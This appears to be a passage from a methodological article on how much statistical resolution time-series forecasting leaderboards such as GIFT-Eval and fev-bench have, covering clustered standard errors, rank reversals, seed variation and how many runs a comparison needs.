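GIFT-Eval, the board with the most entries, scores every model on 97 configurations, each of which is one dataset at one sampling frequency and one horizon. The main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's MAE by the error of a naive forecast so that series in different units can be compared. The board ranks all entries on each configuration and sorts them by mean rank. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the benchmark's original paper, instead ranked models by CRPS, a score for probabilistic forecasts. The board switched to MASE in August 2025.

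Other leaderboards use different data and rules. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 46 of them with extra inputs such as weather or promotions, and reports how often each model beats the others. TIME has 98 test cases and ranks models by the geometric mean of their relative errors. BOOM covers monitoring data from computer systems.

The seed matters less here because a released model has fixed weights. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) reproduced the scores of three pretrained models on a second machine to within about 0.002%. A fourth model, Toto, forecasts by drawing random samples, and its score varied by about 0.2% across three seeds.

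Such stability does not show whether a second pretraining run of the same design would do as well. TinyCast's developer repeated the pretraining, but doing so takes a lot of computing for larger models. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) typically used 96 graphics processors for 13 hours per run and trained each full-scale variant once. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026), a study of synthetic pretraining data, cautions that its confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between pretraining runs.

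### Why 97 configurations count as 28 sources

GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, and four of these supply eight each. A model that forecasts a dataset well at one horizon will often do so at another. Sikder and Pillutla therefore treat each dataset as one independent source.

Their standard errors are cluster-robust, which means that they allow for correlation within a source. Let $d_i$ be the difference between two models on configuration $i$, for example in rank, and $\bar d$ the average over all $n$ configurations. The basic formula is

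$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\left(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\right)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within source $g$ before the total is squared. If eight configurations of one dataset all deviate from the average by 1 in the same direction, they contribute $8^2=64$ to the outer sum. Eight independent configurations with deviations of the same size would contribute about 8. If the deviations within a dataset cancel, the dataset contributes almost nothing.

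Sikder and Pillutla use a version called CR2, which corrects for having few sources. The minimum detectable difference, which they call the resolution, is then

$$(t_{0.975,\nu}+t_{0.80,\nu})\times\text{SE}$$

The two multipliers come from Student's t distribution and replace the 1.96 and 0.84 used for large samples. The degrees of freedom $\nu$ fall between 11 and 17 for pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten, so the minimum detectable difference is about 3.0 standard errors.

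To check the method, they resampled the 28 datasets so that no true difference remained between the models. The CR2 test then gave a false alarm in 5.2% of cases, close to the intended 5%. In simulations where the 97 configurations were correlated, a bootstrap that treated them as independent gave false alarms in 10 to 35% of cases.

### What GIFT-Eval can detect

On September 7, 2026, GIFT-Eval displayed 128 entries. These are four of the nine neighboring pairs in its top ten:

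| Places | Gap in mean rank | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 9.31 | 0.19 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 6.67 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 4.21 | 0.99 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.74 | 0.036 |

Across all nine pairs of neighbors in the top ten, the median gap is 0.91 rank places and the median minimum detectable difference is 6.8. The whole top ten spans 11.0 places, less than twice that detectable difference.

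Only the gap between places 9 and 10 is significant, and it is no longer significant after Holm's correction for nine tests. This gap is much smaller than the one between places 1 and 2, but it varies far less from dataset to dataset. It is below the minimum detectable difference but can still be significant because significance requires a gap of only about 2.1 standard errors.

The number of datasets needed grows with the square of the ratio between the standard error and the gap. For places 4 and 5, the median case, it is

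$$28\times\left(\frac{2.80\times2.24}{0.91}\right)^2\approx1{,}330$$

Without rounding, the requirement is 1,342 datasets, or 48 times as many as the board has. This assumes that new datasets would vary as much as the current ones. The standard error is 1.25 times as large for fev-bench datasets from other sources, which would raise the requirement to about 75 times the board's current number.

Neighbors in the leaderboard's top ten are harder to separate than entries further apart. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 12 differ significantly before correction, compared with about two expected by chance. None remains significant after correction with the CR2 test.

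### The same calculation on other boards

Sikder and Pillutla repeated the analysis on five other boards. The ratio is the minimum detectable difference divided by the median gap between neighbors in the top ten:

| Board | Scored units | Independent sources | Ratio | Neighboring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 100 | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
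| fev-bench-mini | 20 | 15 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
| TIME | 98 | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 27 | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, by series | 6,750 | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, by domain | 6,750 | 23 | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

The counts of separated pairs are before correction for multiple tests. Rankings based on the geometric mean of the errors make it possible to express the differences in relative percent:

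| Board | Median gap in error | Minimum detectable difference in error |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 0.45% | 5.1% |
| fev-bench | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| TIME | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 0.6% | 9.7% |

A gap of 0.5 to 2% between neighbors is therefore typically too small for any of these four boards to detect. The true thresholds may be higher, because CR2 is less reliable for geometric means. When Sikder and Pillutla resampled GIFT-Eval's datasets, CR2 gave false alarms in about 16% of cases. In 28 of the 45 pairs, a single dataset, most often solar power, accounted for over half of the estimated variance.

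More submissions don't make neighboring entries easier to separate. By November 13, GIFT-Eval displayed 170 entries. The median gap between neighbors had shrunk to 0.48 rank places, while the minimum detectable difference had grown to 17.3, raising the ratio of detectable difference to gap from 7.5 to 36.

### What counts as an independent source

The results depend on how one groups the data, most clearly on BOOM. All nine neighboring pairs differ significantly if each of BOOM's 2,554 series counts as independent, but only five do if the series are grouped into 23 domains.

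The formula gives a larger standard error only if the differences within a group tend to be positively correlated. On BOOM, grouping by domain more than triples the minimum detectable difference, from 0.196 to 0.635 rank places. Fewer degrees of freedom explain part of this increase, but the rest suggests that a model that beats another on one series often beats it on other series from the same domain. Treating every series as independent therefore probably understates the uncertainty. Even the domain-level estimate is uncertain, because one domain holds 44% of the data.

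On GIFT-Eval, merging related datasets, such as the ETT series, reduces the 28 sources to 19 but changes the minimum detectable difference only from 6.80 to 6.75 rank places. Leaving out any one dataset puts it between 6.17 and 7.43.

Independent sources also need to resemble the data a user cares about. BOOM can show which models forecast computer-monitoring data better, but a lead there may not carry over to retail sales or electricity demand. The other boards cover more fields. The tests check whether a ranking would hold with another, equally reasonable choice of datasets. Someone interested only in GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations can use the averages as they are.

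### Places that change without a new run

Mean ranks depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a new entry can change the order of two older ones. To see how often this happens, Sikder and Pillutla replayed the update histories of four boards. They counted pairs in the top ten that swapped places although neither model's results had changed:

| Board | Reversed pairs | Updates with a reversal |
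|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 20 | 14 of 141 |
| TIME, rank column | 13 | 12 of 44 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 8 | 3 of 11 |
| fev-bench | 2 | 2 of 30 |
| Total | 43 | 31 of 226 |

TIME's reversals occurred in a secondary column, since the board itself sorts by geometric mean. In the week to September 7, three new entries from unrelated organizations reversed the order of three others on GIFT-Eval:

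| Entry | Mean rank before | Mean rank after |
|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 |

These three held places 4 to 6 before the update, even though they ranked around 21st on an average configuration. No entry near the top wins consistently, and many similar models rank close together. A developer who cites a position should therefore at least give its date, as *TW3Cast* (2026) does for a system that chooses among several pretrained forecasters.

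Sorting by the geometric mean prevents such reversals because each score depends only on the model's own errors and a fixed baseline. But it gives extreme datasets more influence and can produce quite a different order. For example, one GIFT-Eval entry is 43rd by mean rank and 7th by geometric mean.

The choice of rule also affects which models a user might consider. The test can't separate the leader from two other entries by mean rank, or from 16 others by geometric mean. The top ten entries all select or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine of them declare no code for reproducing their results. The group of 16 includes TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model with public weights. This ranking therefore gives little evidence that a user would lose accuracy by choosing a model that is easier to run.

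### The effect of history length

A pretrained model's accuracy also depends on how many past time steps it receives. Sikder and Pillutla found that none of the boards records this. They ran four models on 70 GIFT-Eval configurations with long enough series, first with the history length in the board's reference code and then with only the last 512 steps:

| Model | Change in error with 512 steps | 95% interval |
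|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | +15.3% | +4.1% to +32.6% |
| Toto | +15.3% | +4.0% to +27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | +6.2% | +1.6% to +10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | +2.7% | −0.9% to +6.2% |

The increase is significant for the first three models. On the same configurations, the best and worst of the top ten entries differ by 11.8%. The estimates for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto are larger than this gap, but their intervals are too wide to conclude that the true effects are also larger.

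The cut to 512 steps is severe, since the reference code allows Toto up to 4,096 steps and TimesFM-2.5 up to 15,360. The experiment shows that submitting a model with too little history could matter more than most gaps on the board, but not that anyone has done so. Smaller shortfalls occur in ordinary use. In 13 of 48 test runs, the model received less history than the documented length, usually because the series was too short.

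Sampling can matter too. Toto's error on 12 configurations was 5.5% higher when it returned a single forecast instead of the median of 256 samples. Significance tests can't reveal this or other differences in protocol, so readers can't know whether two entries ran under equal conditions unless the board records their settings.

Some models may also have been pretrained on test data. The original GIFT-Eval paper reports partial overlap for TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, and the leaderboard relies on developers to declare any overlap. fev-bench replaces a model's score on any task with declared overlap with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model. This removes the advantage only if the declaration is complete.

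### Confidence intervals for pairs of models

fev-bench already reports uncertainty. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use a paired bootstrap, which draws 100 tasks at random with replacement and compares two models on the drawn tasks. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. One interval covers the share of tasks on which the first model wins, and another covers the average reduction in error.

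In the published comparison of 21 models, Chronos-2 is significantly better than the rest. The next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, are too close to separate. The printed scores for probabilistic forecasts imply that Chronos-2's error is about 8% below TiRex's, while TiRex's is only about 0.7% below TimesFM-2.5's.

Shchur and colleagues give intervals only for pairs of models because separate intervals don't account for the same tasks tending to be difficult for different models. Separate intervals can therefore be misleading, as results from *Chronos-2* (2026) show. On Chronos Benchmark II, the Chronos-2 model reduces a baseline's error by 46.6% (interval 36.3% to 56.4%), and TimesFM-2.5 reduces it by 42.4% (31.7% to 52.8%). The intervals overlap heavily, yet the difference is significant in a one-sided paired test, with a corrected p-value of about 0.045.

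A paired bootstrap over tasks still treats related tasks as independent. fev-bench avoids repeating a dataset at several horizons, but it includes the ETT data at four sampling frequencies and takes 15 tasks from a single collection of monitoring data. Sikder and Pillutla group its 100 tasks into 39 families. The intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow, though an 8% gap may well remain after correcting for related tasks.

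Wen, Gifford and colleagues keep the different horizons of a dataset together when they resample, though not its different frequencies. They compared a standard Transformer of their own with leading pretrained models:

| Board | Comparison | Difference in MASE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Standard Transformer against TimesFM-2.5 | +0.3% | −2.3% to +3.2% |
| GIFT-Eval | Standard Transformer against Chronos-2 | +1.3% | −1.3% to +4.1% |
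| TIME | Standard Transformer against Chronos-2 | +1.4% | −0.3% to +3.2% |
| TIME | Version with more pretraining data against the standard one | −1.4% | −2.5% to −0.5% |

The last two gaps are equally large, but only the final one, between two versions of one model, is significant. Each version was pretrained only once, so the gain might be smaller if both were pretrained again.

### Treating small gaps as ties

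Ordinary ranks ignore the size of a gap. Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *MarathonTS*, a benchmark of methods that generate synthetic time series, count gaps within the noise as ties. For each dataset and measure, they estimate the noise from how much the score of a random baseline changes between neighboring seeds. A method's rank is then

$$1+(\text{methods better by more than the noise})+\tfrac12(\text{methods within the noise})$$

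Suppose three models have errors of 0.400, 0.404 and 0.408, and the noise is 0.005. The first two tie, as do the last two, but the first clearly beats the third. The ranks are therefore 1.5, 2 and 2.5 instead of 1, 2 and 3. A tiny change in error changes these ranks only if it pushes a gap across the noise threshold.

A forecasting board could adopt this rule, but many pretrained models give the same forecasts on every run, so it would need another way to estimate the noise, perhaps from variation between test periods. The ranks would still depend on the choice of datasets and on which other models are included. Varshavskiy and colleagues address the choice of datasets with separate tests across their nine datasets. These tests leave 15 of 24 methods in the top tier, meaning that they don't show those methods to be worse than the leader. The researchers describe adding datasets as the main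 way to increase the power of such comparisons.

### Live leaderboards

A live board collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no model can have been trained on them. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces one built from public data streams such as weather, river flow and cryptocurrency prices. The board scores each model only on data released after the model was added. Its registry contains 17 datasets, but the published results use 10 because the others had occasional missing data.

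The live board ranks models very differently from the fixed boards. Chronos-2 leads GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME among the eight models in the comparison. On the live board, Moirai-2.0 has the best average rank for probabilistic forecasts, at 2.30 among 12 models, compared with 7.25 for Chronos-2 and 9.20 for TimesFM-2.5. Across four weekly snapshots, the lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, and Moirai-2.0 never led.

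Wen, Zhou and colleagues attribute the different order largely to how well models cope with changing data. Chance could also explain much of it. With 12 models and 10 datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by about 5.3 to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test. Moirai-2.0 leads Chronos-2 by 4.95, just below that threshold, and TimesFM-2.5 by 6.90, which is above it. A weekly snapshot contains even less data, so the leader could easily change from week to week even if the models' true accuracy stayed the same.

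TimesFM-2.5 also has the best average rank on the same board for point forecasts, at 3.30. Its probabilistic forecasts may be poor on these streams, but the way the board converts each model's output into a common format could also have made them look worse than they are.

More weeks of data would help to show whether a lead lasts, which a fixed test period can't do. But they would come from the same 10 streams, so they would provide little evidence of how the models perform on other kinds of data. New test cases made from old ones have the same limit. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, modify series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, for example by strengthening a trend, to see how models respond. This can help a user choose a model for strongly trending data, but it doesn't add independent sources of data.

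## How to weigh a particular gap, step by step

The steps start with differences in protocol and test-set selection, before any statistics, because either can produce the whole gap and neither shows up in a standard error.

### Fix the claim and the unit

The first step is to write down which two models the claim compares, the datasets, horizons and measure used, and whether the gap is in relative percent or percentage points. The second is to decide how general the claim is. A claim about two trained networks needs only enough test cases. A claim about two architectures on one dataset also needs repeated runs, and a general claim needs many datasets.

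The choice of error measure can decide which model wins. In the main results of Abeywickrama and colleagues, their forecaster EntroPE has a lower MSE than TimeMosaic on six of eight datasets, and its average MSE is 2.1% lower. But TimeMosaic has the lower MAE on all eight, and EntroPE's average MAE is 2.4% higher. The claim that EntroPE forecasts better than TimeMosaic is therefore too vague to test unless it names the measure.

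### Check the protocol and look for test-set selection

These questions cover the differences that have most often changed rankings:

- Did both models have the same inputs, a suitable lookback window and a similar amount of tuning?
- Did the researchers choose settings and stopping points on validation data?
- Did they run the older model themselves or copy its score?
- Is each score an average over runs or the best run?
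- Did the test code score every case?
- Did both models train on the same loss, the error that training minimizes?

The last question is whether the models were trained on the same loss. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), a guide to common mistakes, describes papers that compare models by MAE after training the new model on absolute errors and its rivals on squared errors. Training on absolute errors favors MAE, so the new model has an advantage unrelated to its architecture.

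They also insist on including very simple forecasts. If a series is close to a random walk, repeating the last value is about the best forecast possible, and a small lead over it is probably luck. Without this forecast, a table for such data can't show whether any model learned something useful.

A difference in protocol can matter even when it isn't a mistake. Abeywickrama and colleagues chose settings for the new model, EntroPE, on validation data, separately for each dataset and horizon. For the competing models they re-ran, they matched the training budget but kept the settings from the original papers. Using validation data avoids selecting settings on the test set, but only EntroPE was tuned for this comparison.

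If a paper doesn't answer these questions, the answers may be in the code. The training loop shows whether test scores influence the stopping point, and the scripts list the settings for each model. Moretti and colleagues advise against combining new results with published ones unless the evaluation setup is identical, for example on a shared benchmarking platform. If a known difference could plausibly change scores by more than the gap, the table can't support the claim, whatever the remaining steps show.

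### Find or borrow a seed standard deviation

The best source is the paper's own appendix. The next best is another study that ran the same model on the same dataset several times. Failing that, a reader can borrow a value from a similar model, but the range is wide. Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023), in *TSPP*, a benchmarking framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained each of these models 256 times on electricity data, with a horizon of 24 hours. The percentages follow from their means and standard deviations:

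| Model | Type of network | Seed standard deviation, % of MAE | Standard error of a gap between two single runs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-HITS | Feedforward | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| N-BEATS | Feedforward | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MTGNN | Graph network | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| TFT | Recurrent layers with attention | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| DeepAR | Recurrent | 3.3 | 4.6 |

With so many runs, these standard deviations are precise, unlike estimates from three or five runs. A 1% gap would be about three standard errors between two models as stable as N-HITS, but less than a quarter of a standard error between two as variable as DeepAR.

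When the value is borrowed, it is safest to calculate twice, with a low and a high value. If both lead to the same verdict, the missing number doesn't matter; otherwise, the table doesn't settle the question. The invented forecasting row uses $s = 0.005$, or 1.25% of the MSE, in the middle of this range.

### Add the test-set error

For classification, the size of the test set is public even if the paper omits it. Papers usually don't report $q$, the share of test cases that exactly one of the two models gets right, but the two accuracies limit its range. If the accuracies are 90% and 91%, $q$ must lie between 1% and 19%, so the standard error of the gap on 300 cases is between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The invented row assumes that $q$ is 6%, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points.

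For forecasting, the calculation requires the error in each test window. Papers rarely report these errors, but readers can compute them if the researchers released their forecasts or trained networks. Otherwise, readers can only note that the seed standard deviation omits this uncertainty. The number of windows can't substitute for the errors, because overlapping windows are far from independent.

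The two standard errors combine as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{seed}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2}$$

This is slightly too cautious, because some of the variation between seeds on a fixed test set also depends on which cases that set contains.

### Count the datasets and look for a re-evaluation

For a general claim, it helps to count the independent sources of data and check whether one of them produces most of the average gap. Abeywickrama and colleagues also tested EntroPE on 14 classification datasets. Its average accuracy is 76.0%, compared with 72.7% for TSLANet, a convolutional network. Nearly all of that lead comes from one dataset, StandWalkJump, which has 15 test cases. EntroPE gets 11 of them right and TSLANet gets 4. On the other 13 datasets, EntroPE's average lead is 0.03 points.

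Removing a single dataset can mislead too, because EntroPE loses by an unusually large margin on Cricket. The median difference over all 14 datasets is 1.3 points in EntroPE's favor. It wins on nine, loses on four and ties on one, which gives a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.27, excluding the tie. EntroPE may well be slightly better, but the evidence is much weaker than a 3.4-point lead suggests.

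If a re-evaluation tuned both models properly, its gap deserves more weight than the original one. If the two studies agree, the gap is less likely to come from a lucky seed or a favorable protocol. It could still come from luck in the test data, since both studies usually score the same test period or cases. If no re-evaluation exists, later papers that re-ran both models as baselines can serve as a rough replacement, unless they copied each other's numbers.

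### Verdicts on the two invented rows

With a gap $g$ and a standard error SE, the probability that the model with the better score really is better is

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This assumes normally distributed errors, a correct standard error, an unbiased protocol and no prior knowledge of how large the true gap might be. In the forecasting row, the MSEs are 0.400 and 0.396. In the classification row, the accuracies are 90% and 91% on 300 cases.

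| Row and sources of error | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Probability that the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, one run each, seeds only | 0.0071 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Forecasting, five runs each, seeds only | 0.0032 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| Forecasting, one run each, seeds and test period | 0.0092 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Forecasting, five runs each, seeds and test period | 0.0066 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
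| Classification, test cases only | 1.4 points | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Classification, test cases and seeds | 2.0 points | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The test-period error of 0.0058 comes from the earlier example with strongly correlated hours. The last line assumes a seed standard deviation of one percentage point. The lines for five runs assume that the average gap stays at 0.004, although more runs would probably change it.

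In both rows, the newer model is more likely to be better than worse, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. The five-run lines also show that repeated training removes only part of the uncertainty. If we count only the variation between seeds, four extra runs per model raise the probability that the newer model is better from 0.71 to 0.90. If we also count the variation between test periods, they raise it only from 0.67 to 0.73, and even unlimited runs would not raise it above about 0.75.

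These probabilities concern only which model is better, not whether the difference is useful in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work on retail sales data in which simpler methods could lead to better inventory decisions than sophisticated machine learning models. If switching models would take extra computing or effort, a reader could reasonably ignore both gaps.

### Shrink the gap

A measured gap is the true gap plus an error, and a surprisingly large one is more likely than not to include some luck in the winner's favor. Shrinkage corrects for this using what the reader knows about similar models. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of true gaps between comparable models, centered on zero, and $e$ the standard error of the measured gap. Measured gaps then have a variance of $t^2+e^2$, of which only $t^2$ is real. The best estimate of the true gap is

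$$\hat g=\frac{t^2}{t^2+e^2}\,g$$

In the classification row, $e$ is 1.4 points. If true gaps between comparable classifiers are typically about one point, so that $t = 1$, the weight is $1/(1+1.96)\approx0.34$. The best estimate of the newer model's lead is then about a third of a point, or one test case in 300.

The knowledge that large gaps are rare also lowers the probability that the order is right, to $\Phi(\sqrt{w}\,g/e)$, where $w$ is the weight. The table gives both numbers for single runs. It uses only the test-case error for classification and only the seed error, 1.8%, for forecasting:

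| $t$, in points or relative percent | Classification, weight | Classification, probability | Forecasting, weight | Forecasting, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The answer depends heavily on $t$, which nobody knows exactly, but a fair re-evaluation gives a rough value. The four neural forecasters that Brigato and colleagues tuned on ETTh2 have average MSEs with a standard deviation of 0.57%. The difference between two models varies $\sqrt2$ times as much, so $t$ is about 0.8%. Part of that spread is seed noise, so the true $t$ is probably lower for these models on this dataset. It would be much higher for a comparison between a linear model and a Transformer on data where channels strongly influence each other. In general, $t$ should be small for two variants of one architecture and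 larger for very different designs.

Baczek and colleagues searched for good settings for models that forecast traffic speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area and recorded each model's best MAE. They then retrained each winning configuration more than 100 times. The average MAE was higher than the recorded one by 2.8% for TFT, 1.2% for DCRNN (another graph network), 1.1% for DeepAR and 0.7% for MTGNN. DCRNN's lead over MTGNN shrank from 1.4% to 0.9%. That smaller lead is still more than ten standard errors, counting only variation between seeds, so enough training runs can show that a gap below 1% is real on a given test set.

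N-BEATS kept the same score, and N-HITS improved by 5.5%, which a lucky search result can't explain. Shrinkage is an average effect, so an individual model's score doesn't have to get worse.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Someone planning a comparison can turn the question around and ask how many seeds would reveal a true difference of $d$. A test at the 5% level with 80% power requires $d$ to be 2.80 standard errors. With $n$ runs per model, the standard error is $\sqrt2\,s/\sqrt n$, so

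$$n=2\times2.80^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

For an MSE of 0.400 and $s = 0.005$, this gives:

| True difference | In MSE | Runs per model, unpaired | Pairs of runs, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.002 | 98 | 49 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 25 | 12 |
| 2% | 0.008 | 6 or 7 | 3 |

Halving the difference $d$ or doubling $s$ quadruples the number of runs. The formula treats $s$ as known. A t-test must estimate it, so it needs about one more run per model, or two or three more pairs in a paired test. To detect a 1% difference, two models as stable as N-BEATS in the study by Baczek and colleagues would need four or five runs each, while two like TFT would need 46 and two like DeepAR 167.

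In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computer science students, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends at least ten seeds and calls 30 comfortable. With the invented $s$, ten seeds would give about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 1%, and 30 would give about 86%. A fixed minimum is useful, but the number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gap.

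Researchers usually estimate $s$ from a pilot study, a small set of trial runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, examined this approach in reinforcement learning, where results vary a lot between runs. An estimate from five pilot runs can easily be 40% too low. In their example, which uses a one-sided test, that error would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 are needed. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula gives.

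They also show that five runs can mislead, since two sets of five from the same algorithm differed significantly ($p = 0.031$). They prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two models to have different standard deviations, and advise against bootstrapping fewer than 20 runs.

Too few runs can also hide a large difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a machine learning study outside time series, found no significant difference between its new method and the rivals in one noisy environment when it tested five seeds. Simulations based on those seeds suggested that, if the rivals' worst-case errors were 50% higher, a five-seed test would detect the difference only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for 15. The simulations reused the same five results per method, so their estimate of the spread could be wrong. With 15 seeds, the new method was significantly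 better than every rival.

### When runs are expensive

Pairing is the easiest way to reduce the number of runs needed if the scores are correlated. With a correlation of $r$, it multiplies that number by $1-r$, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 90% before the small-sample correction. A correlation that high is plausible mainly when the two versions share trained weights. A few pilot pairs will show whether $r$ is clearly above zero, though not its exact value.

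Another option is to train the cheaper model more often. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}}$$

If both models' scores have standard deviation $s$ across runs, three runs of each give a standard error of 0.82 $s$ for the gap between their means. Three runs of the model that needs more compute and 20 of the other reduce it to 0.62 $s$. Adding more runs of only the second model can't bring it below 0.58 $s$.

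For a general claim, extra runs are more useful on new datasets than on the same one. If the standard deviations are similar, one run on each of eight datasets averages out seed luck about as well as eight runs on one dataset, and it also averages out luck in the test data. Researchers can also drop weak baselines from the extra runs and use the time on the closest rival, since it doesn't take ten seeds to confirm that a model trails by 20%.

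Extra runs may also need less compute than expected. Baczek and colleagues report that training TFT on the electricity data took about 12 minutes on average, so 98 runs would take around 19 hours on their machine. Even if each run used all eight of the machine's GPUs, the total would be about 150 GPU hours, compared with the 1,344 they allowed for tuning each model on each dataset.

If more runs are impossible, researchers should publish the minimum detectable difference and describe any smaller gap as unresolved. To claim that two models perform equally well, they can use Krishnamachari's method, which is to choose a margin before the experiment, such as 1%, and check that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within it.

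### What to report

Krishnamachari recommends reporting the absolute difference, relative difference, confidence interval, conditions and test result, in that order. For the forecasting row with five runs per model, that could read: "The newer model's MSE is lower by 0.004, or 1.0% (95% interval −0.8% to 2.8%), on this dataset at horizon 96; Welch's test, p = 0.24." These results are consistent with a small loss or a useful gain, and they don't establish that the models are equivalent within 1%. The sentence should also state that the interval covers variation between seeds but not the choice of test period.

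The eight guidelines of Hewamalage and colleagues focus on forecasting, with advice on simple benchmarks, data leakage, splitting the data and choosing measures. They recommend calculating several measures and naming one as primary. None of them includes repeated training runs. Krishnamachari's ten-point minimum includes repeated training runs, confidence intervals, paired comparisons and examples where the new method doesn't help, but it isn't specific to time series.

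Moretti and colleagues propose a model card, a short standard form for each forecaster. Its fields include the lookback window, scaling, calendar inputs and which parameters the channels share. The card would have revealed several of the differences that changed rankings in their experiments. It has no field for the number of seeds, the tuning budget or the rule for choosing the final model, so a paper needs to state those separately.

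The most useful addition is a file with the score of every run and the forecast or predicted label for every test case, which takes almost no effort to provide. Readers could use it to calculate the seed standard deviation, the disagreements between classifiers and the errors in each block of time. They could also find failed runs, which probably explain why DeepAR's MAE on Wikipedia page views in the experiments of Baczek and colleagues has a mean of 9,109 and a standard deviation of 47,456, while the other models average between 308 and 332.
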